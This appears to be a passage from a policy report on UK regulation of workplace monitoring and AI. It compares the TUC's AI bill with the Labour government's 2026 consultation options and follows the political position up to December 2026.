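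Linklaters (2024) was more favourable. It thought the bill was not overly prescriptive and called it a "ready-made framework" for future legislation. It also noted that the penalties were light compared with those in the EU's AI Act. A company that breaks the EU ban on emotion recognition at work risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the TUC bill, it would face compensation claims from individual workers.

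Reed Smith thought Parliament was unlikely to pass the bill as drafted, even if a new government decided to legislate. Some of the bill's natural supporters also treat it as unfinished. The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) reports that John McDonnell, an MP who had backed Whitley's bill, asked a meeting of freelance journalists in June 2026 how their union could "refine" the TUC's proposals and take them forward.

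## What has the Labour government done about it?

Before taking office, Labour promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate over surveillance technology. It then passed its main employment statute without that duty and, in July 2026, asked the public whether new rules were needed. By early December 2026, it had not changed the law.

### A promise that missed the Act

Before the July 2024 election, Labour published the Plan to Make Work Pay, its programme of employment reform. It promised that employers' proposals to introduce surveillance technologies would "at a minimum" be "subject to consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement". Employers would consult and negotiate with trade unions or, where there was no union, with elected staff representatives. Existing collective agreements on surveillance would stand. The TUC quotes the passage in its response to the 2026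 consultation.

That wording goes further than a duty to consult, but it covers only surveillance, so it would not help someone who is losing their job to a generative AI tool.

Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act 2025 without a legal duty to consult workers on AI. Amendments that would have required AI assessments, including Amendment 150, did not become law. In July 2026, the UK government acknowledged that a general duty would need new primary legislation.

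While the bill was before Parliament, Prospect was arguing for more than the Plan offered. Clancy's call in January 2025 for consultation on AI in the civil service went beyond surveillance, as did the TUC bill, which Prospect had already endorsed.

Ministers seem to have decided fairly early to deal with monitoring separately. The British Retail Consortium (BRC), a trade body, has been discussing the proposals with the government since summer 2025, months before the bill became law. According to the BRC's *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, a briefing for its members, the government first planned to make a code of practice its lead proposal, rather than a legal duty.

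The Act may even lead to more monitoring. In *Workplace surveillance technologies*, the law firm Osborne Clarke expects more employers to adopt surveillance tools, partly because of changes to unfair dismissal law and the need to guard against harassment by third parties such as customers, both of which the Act addresses.

### What the government asked in 2026

The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and applied to England, Wales and Scotland. The government replaced the Plan's term "surveillance technologies" with "workplace monitoring technologies" because the tools now do more than observe people. The new term covers door-entry systems that log attendance as well as AI that allocates shifts.

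In their foreword, ministers repeated the promise of consultation and negotiation, but without the words "at a minimum". They then asked whether regulation was necessary. The government wrote that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem, although the promise, as the TUC quotes it, was not conditional on such evidence.

The evidence on how many employers monitor staff is poor. The government cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in 2023 research for the Information Commissioner's Office. Other estimates range from 20%, apparently from Prospect's 2022 survey of tech workers, to 85%, apparently from a survey of employers. Monitoring that workers don't know about may explain part of the gap.

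The promise was about consulting staff before monitoring starts, and better figures on monitoring would not show how often employers do that. The government's public consultation asked respondents what they had been told in advance and whether their employer had engaged with workers. But people choose whether to respond, so their answers won't give a reliable national rate.

The government also proposed eight principles of good practice, covering such matters as clear purpose, proportionality, human oversight and regular review. One is "worker engagement and voice", which an employer might follow by trying a system with a small group and adjusting it based on their feedback. The options differ mainly in how much legal pressure they would put on employers to follow such principles.

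**Option A** is a statutory code of practice with more detailed guidance. The business secretary would issue the code under the same 1992 Act that governs redundancy consultation. Employment tribunals would take the code into account in relevant cases and could adjust compensation by up to 25% if an employer had unreasonably ignored it. The government asked whether the code should carry this sanction, which is not yet settled.

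If the office employer that scores staff by keystrokes ignored the code, its staff could not bring a claim for that alone. If it later dismissed someone over low scores and lost an unfair dismissal case, the tribunal could raise an award of £20,000 to as much as £25,000. A colleague who kept their job but spent years under the same faulty score would get nothing from the code. Workers who are not employees would benefit less often, because they cannot claim unfair dismissal. The government accepts that a code "would not mandate worker consultation".

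**Option B** is a legal duty to consult and negotiate, in wording close to the Plan's. The employer would have to start in good time and give representatives a genuine chance to influence the outcome, but would not need their agreement. The government describes a lighter version, in which the employer provides information, invites comments and records how it considered them. A stronger version would also set minimum consultation periods, specify what information the employer must provide and require negotiation with a view to agreement, and only this version would clearly keep Labour's promise.

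**Option C** is non-statutory guidance, such as checklists, case studies and advice for particular industries. The government could update it quickly, but workers would gain no remedy if an employer ignored it. The BRC, which regards option B as the most burdensome for employers, concedes that guidance would give rogue employers little incentive to change. The government suggests that guidance could produce evidence for a later decision on whether to legislate. That would be a sensible way to test an uncertain policy, but it would postpone a duty that Labour promised in 2024.

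### How close is option B to the TUC bill?

Option B and the TUC bill overlap, but each covers systems that the other might miss, so Prospect could not treat them as the same proposal.

| | Option B | TUC bill |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies covered | Digital tools that collect, track, analyse or make decisions from information about workers, with or without AI | AI that makes or supports significant decisions about workers or jobseekers |
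| Trigger | Introducing or significantly changing a tool; the government asked whether to limit the duty to high-risk uses or require a request | High-risk decision-making, with further consultation every 12 months |
| Who is consulted | A recognised union or, if there is none, elected representatives; direct consultation is also under discussion | Affected workers directly, and their union or representatives |
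| Timing | In good time before introduction; no minimum period decided | Direct consultation complete, and talks with representatives begun, at least one month before use |
| May the employer proceed without agreement? | Yes, although the government asked about exceptions for specified high-risk cases | Yes |
| Remedies | Tribunal claims, possibly with protective awards; the government also asked about suspending the technology | Tribunal compensation, with the maximum left blank; recommendations in claims over direct consultation |

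Option B would cover a program that counts keystrokes by a fixed formula, but an employer could argue that the program isn't AI under the TUC bill. The TUC bill would cover a supermarket system that sets shifts from footfall and weather, but that system might not count as monitoring under option B if it used no information about workers.

Generative tools that do creative work prompted the Channel Four branch's motion, but neither proposal clearly covers them. Option B might apply if a video-editing tool also logged how fast each editor worked, but the consultation would then be about the logging.

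The government raised enforcement options that go beyond the TUC bill. It asked whether employers should have to pause and offer alternatives, or seek outside mediation, if representatives object. It also asked whether employers should need representatives' agreement before going ahead in specified high-risk cases, which would give representatives a veto. It proposed none of these measures, and having no legislative duty was also an option.

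### The objections to a legal duty

The first difficulty the government raises is how to define the technology. A broad definition could force employers to consult over trivial tools, a narrow one would encourage them to buy products that fall just outside it, and either could soon be out of date.

The law could avoid much of this by basing the duty on how an employer uses a tool. One trigger the government sought views on is the use of monitoring to assess performance or decide on discipline, pay or dismissal. A door-entry log kept for fire safety would then fall outside the duty until managers used it to discipline latecomers. Parliament could also require consultation whenever monitoring is risky enough to need an impact assessment under data protection law. Employers would still argue about borderline cases, but they already have to decide whether their monitoring needs an assessment.

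Timing is a harder problem, because employers often introduce software in stages. A monitoring system may begin as a pilot, spread to other teams and gain new functions through updates, whereas a redundancy has a date. The government and the BRC both doubt that it would be clear when an employer had to consult. Repeated consultation could also wear out the representatives.

A duty to consult when a system's purpose or use changes significantly would cover the clearest cases. It would apply to an update that began sending scores to the managers who set bonuses, but not to one that fixed a fault. The annual consultation in the TUC's bill would be a fallback for changes that are small individually but large together. An employer and union could also agree review dates in advance. An employer could still describe a major change as routine, so representatives would need information about updates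 as well as new systems.

The cost to small firms is a reasonable concern, since a business without a personnel department might struggle to run elections or negotiate, but the duty could vary with the size of the firm. The 2004 consultation regulations start at 50 employees, and the TUC bill would let ministers exempt firms with fewer than 10 from some duties. A small employer could instead explain an AI tool at a staff meeting, take comments and keep a note of its response. Exempting small firms entirely would be cheaper still, but their staff are unlikely to have any other formal way to object. The government gave no estimate of what any version would cost.

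The government also wants the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and fears that long negotiations could put employers off useful technology. The length of the delay would depend on the rules. Respondents could choose a limit of one, three or six months, or no limit. A month is short compared with the years an employer expects to use a system.

The TUC answers this objection by arguing that employers who skip consultation deploy technology less effectively, because they lose workers' trust and expertise. As evidence, it cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how employers involved them in technology decisions. The survey shows a serious lack of trust among Prospect's members, but it does not show that their employers' systems worked badly or that a legal duty would have improved them.

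Another union, the Communication Workers Union (CWU), used examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial services work. In *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the CWU's Eastern No5 Branch summarised the union's argument that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence and makes staff more likely to leave, at significant cost to employers. The government agrees that excessive monitoring is associated with lower motivation and higher staff turnover. If so, consultation that slows the adoption of a bad system could save an employer money. But it would also slow the adoption of good systems, and neither side has measured which effect is larger.

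The government's most striking figures don't fill this gap. It cites research by the polling company Gallup, which found that business units in the top half for employee engagement had more than double the chance of success of those in the bottom half. Engagement here broadly means how involved and enthusiastic people are about their work. But staff can be enthusiastic at a firm that never consults them, and success may itself make people more enthusiastic. The government cites no measured results from countries where consultation on monitoring is compulsory.

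Software may control much of the working day for platform workers, such as taxi drivers and couriers who get jobs through an app. But they are typically not employees, and they rarely share a workplace where they could elect representatives. The government suggests that a duty to consult would be easiest to apply to employees. It adds that data protection law already gives platform workers safeguards against significant decisions made solely by machine.

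But those individual rights give drivers no collective say in how the app allocates work. Osborne Clarke points out that recent EU law requires platforms to involve workers' representatives in the use of AI and algorithmic decision-making, so European legislators did not think the practical obstacles ruled this out. A platform that can offer a driver a job by phone could presumably also send them a ballot. But member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the law, and it is too early to know how well it works.

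### The position in December 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, soon after the consultation opened. Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Jonathan Reynolds had returned as business secretary. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor who had set the G7 ambition, lost her job in the same reshuffle.

The Department for Business and Trade issued the consultation with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Kate Dearden, as employment rights minister, and Kanishka Narayan, as AI minister, signed the foreword. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, Burnham renamed the first department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and divided the second department's work among other departments. The TUC therefore addressed its September response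 to a department whose name does not appear on the consultation paper.

A duty to consult would concern both the business department and the Cabinet Office. Reynolds's renamed business department is handling the consultation and would have to draft the duty, but the Cabinet Office now leads on AI strategy and on AI adoption in the civil service, and has the task of using AI to promote growth and change public services.

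Relations with the unions have improved. *What happened at TUC Congress?* (Jarvis, 2026) described the mood at the TUC's annual conference in Brighton that September as much more optimistic than in recent years. Delegates passed Composite 13, a motion on AI that unions had assembled from related motions and amendments.

In Motion 61, one of the proposals unions submitted beforehand, the CWU called for a new national AI plan, a role for unions in investment decisions and stronger enforcement powers for the Fair Work Agency, the state body that enforces employment rights. The public service union UNISON proposed adding a statutory duty on public bodies to disclose their use of AI and consult unions before deploying it. That duty would cover many of Prospect's members in government, but not those in private companies.

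Prospect did not submit Motion 61 or either of the published amendments to it. In a separate motion to the TUC, *Motion 74 Europe* (2026), Prospect argued that the EU was increasingly deciding matters important to British workers, including AI regulation, without the UK's involvement. It wanted the TUC to press for the deepest possible partnership with the EU.

Unions have kept up the pressure since the consultation closed. In November, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces, says TUC Cymru* (Shipton, 2026) reported a call from the TUC's Welsh body to stop excluding workers from discussions about how employers introduce AI. The underlying report came out of a workshop with 20 union representatives, so it is better evidence of what representatives want than of how often employers exclude them.

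The government has promised to publish a response to the consultation but has not given a date. It appears not to have published one by 3 December, when *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the policy as under consideration.
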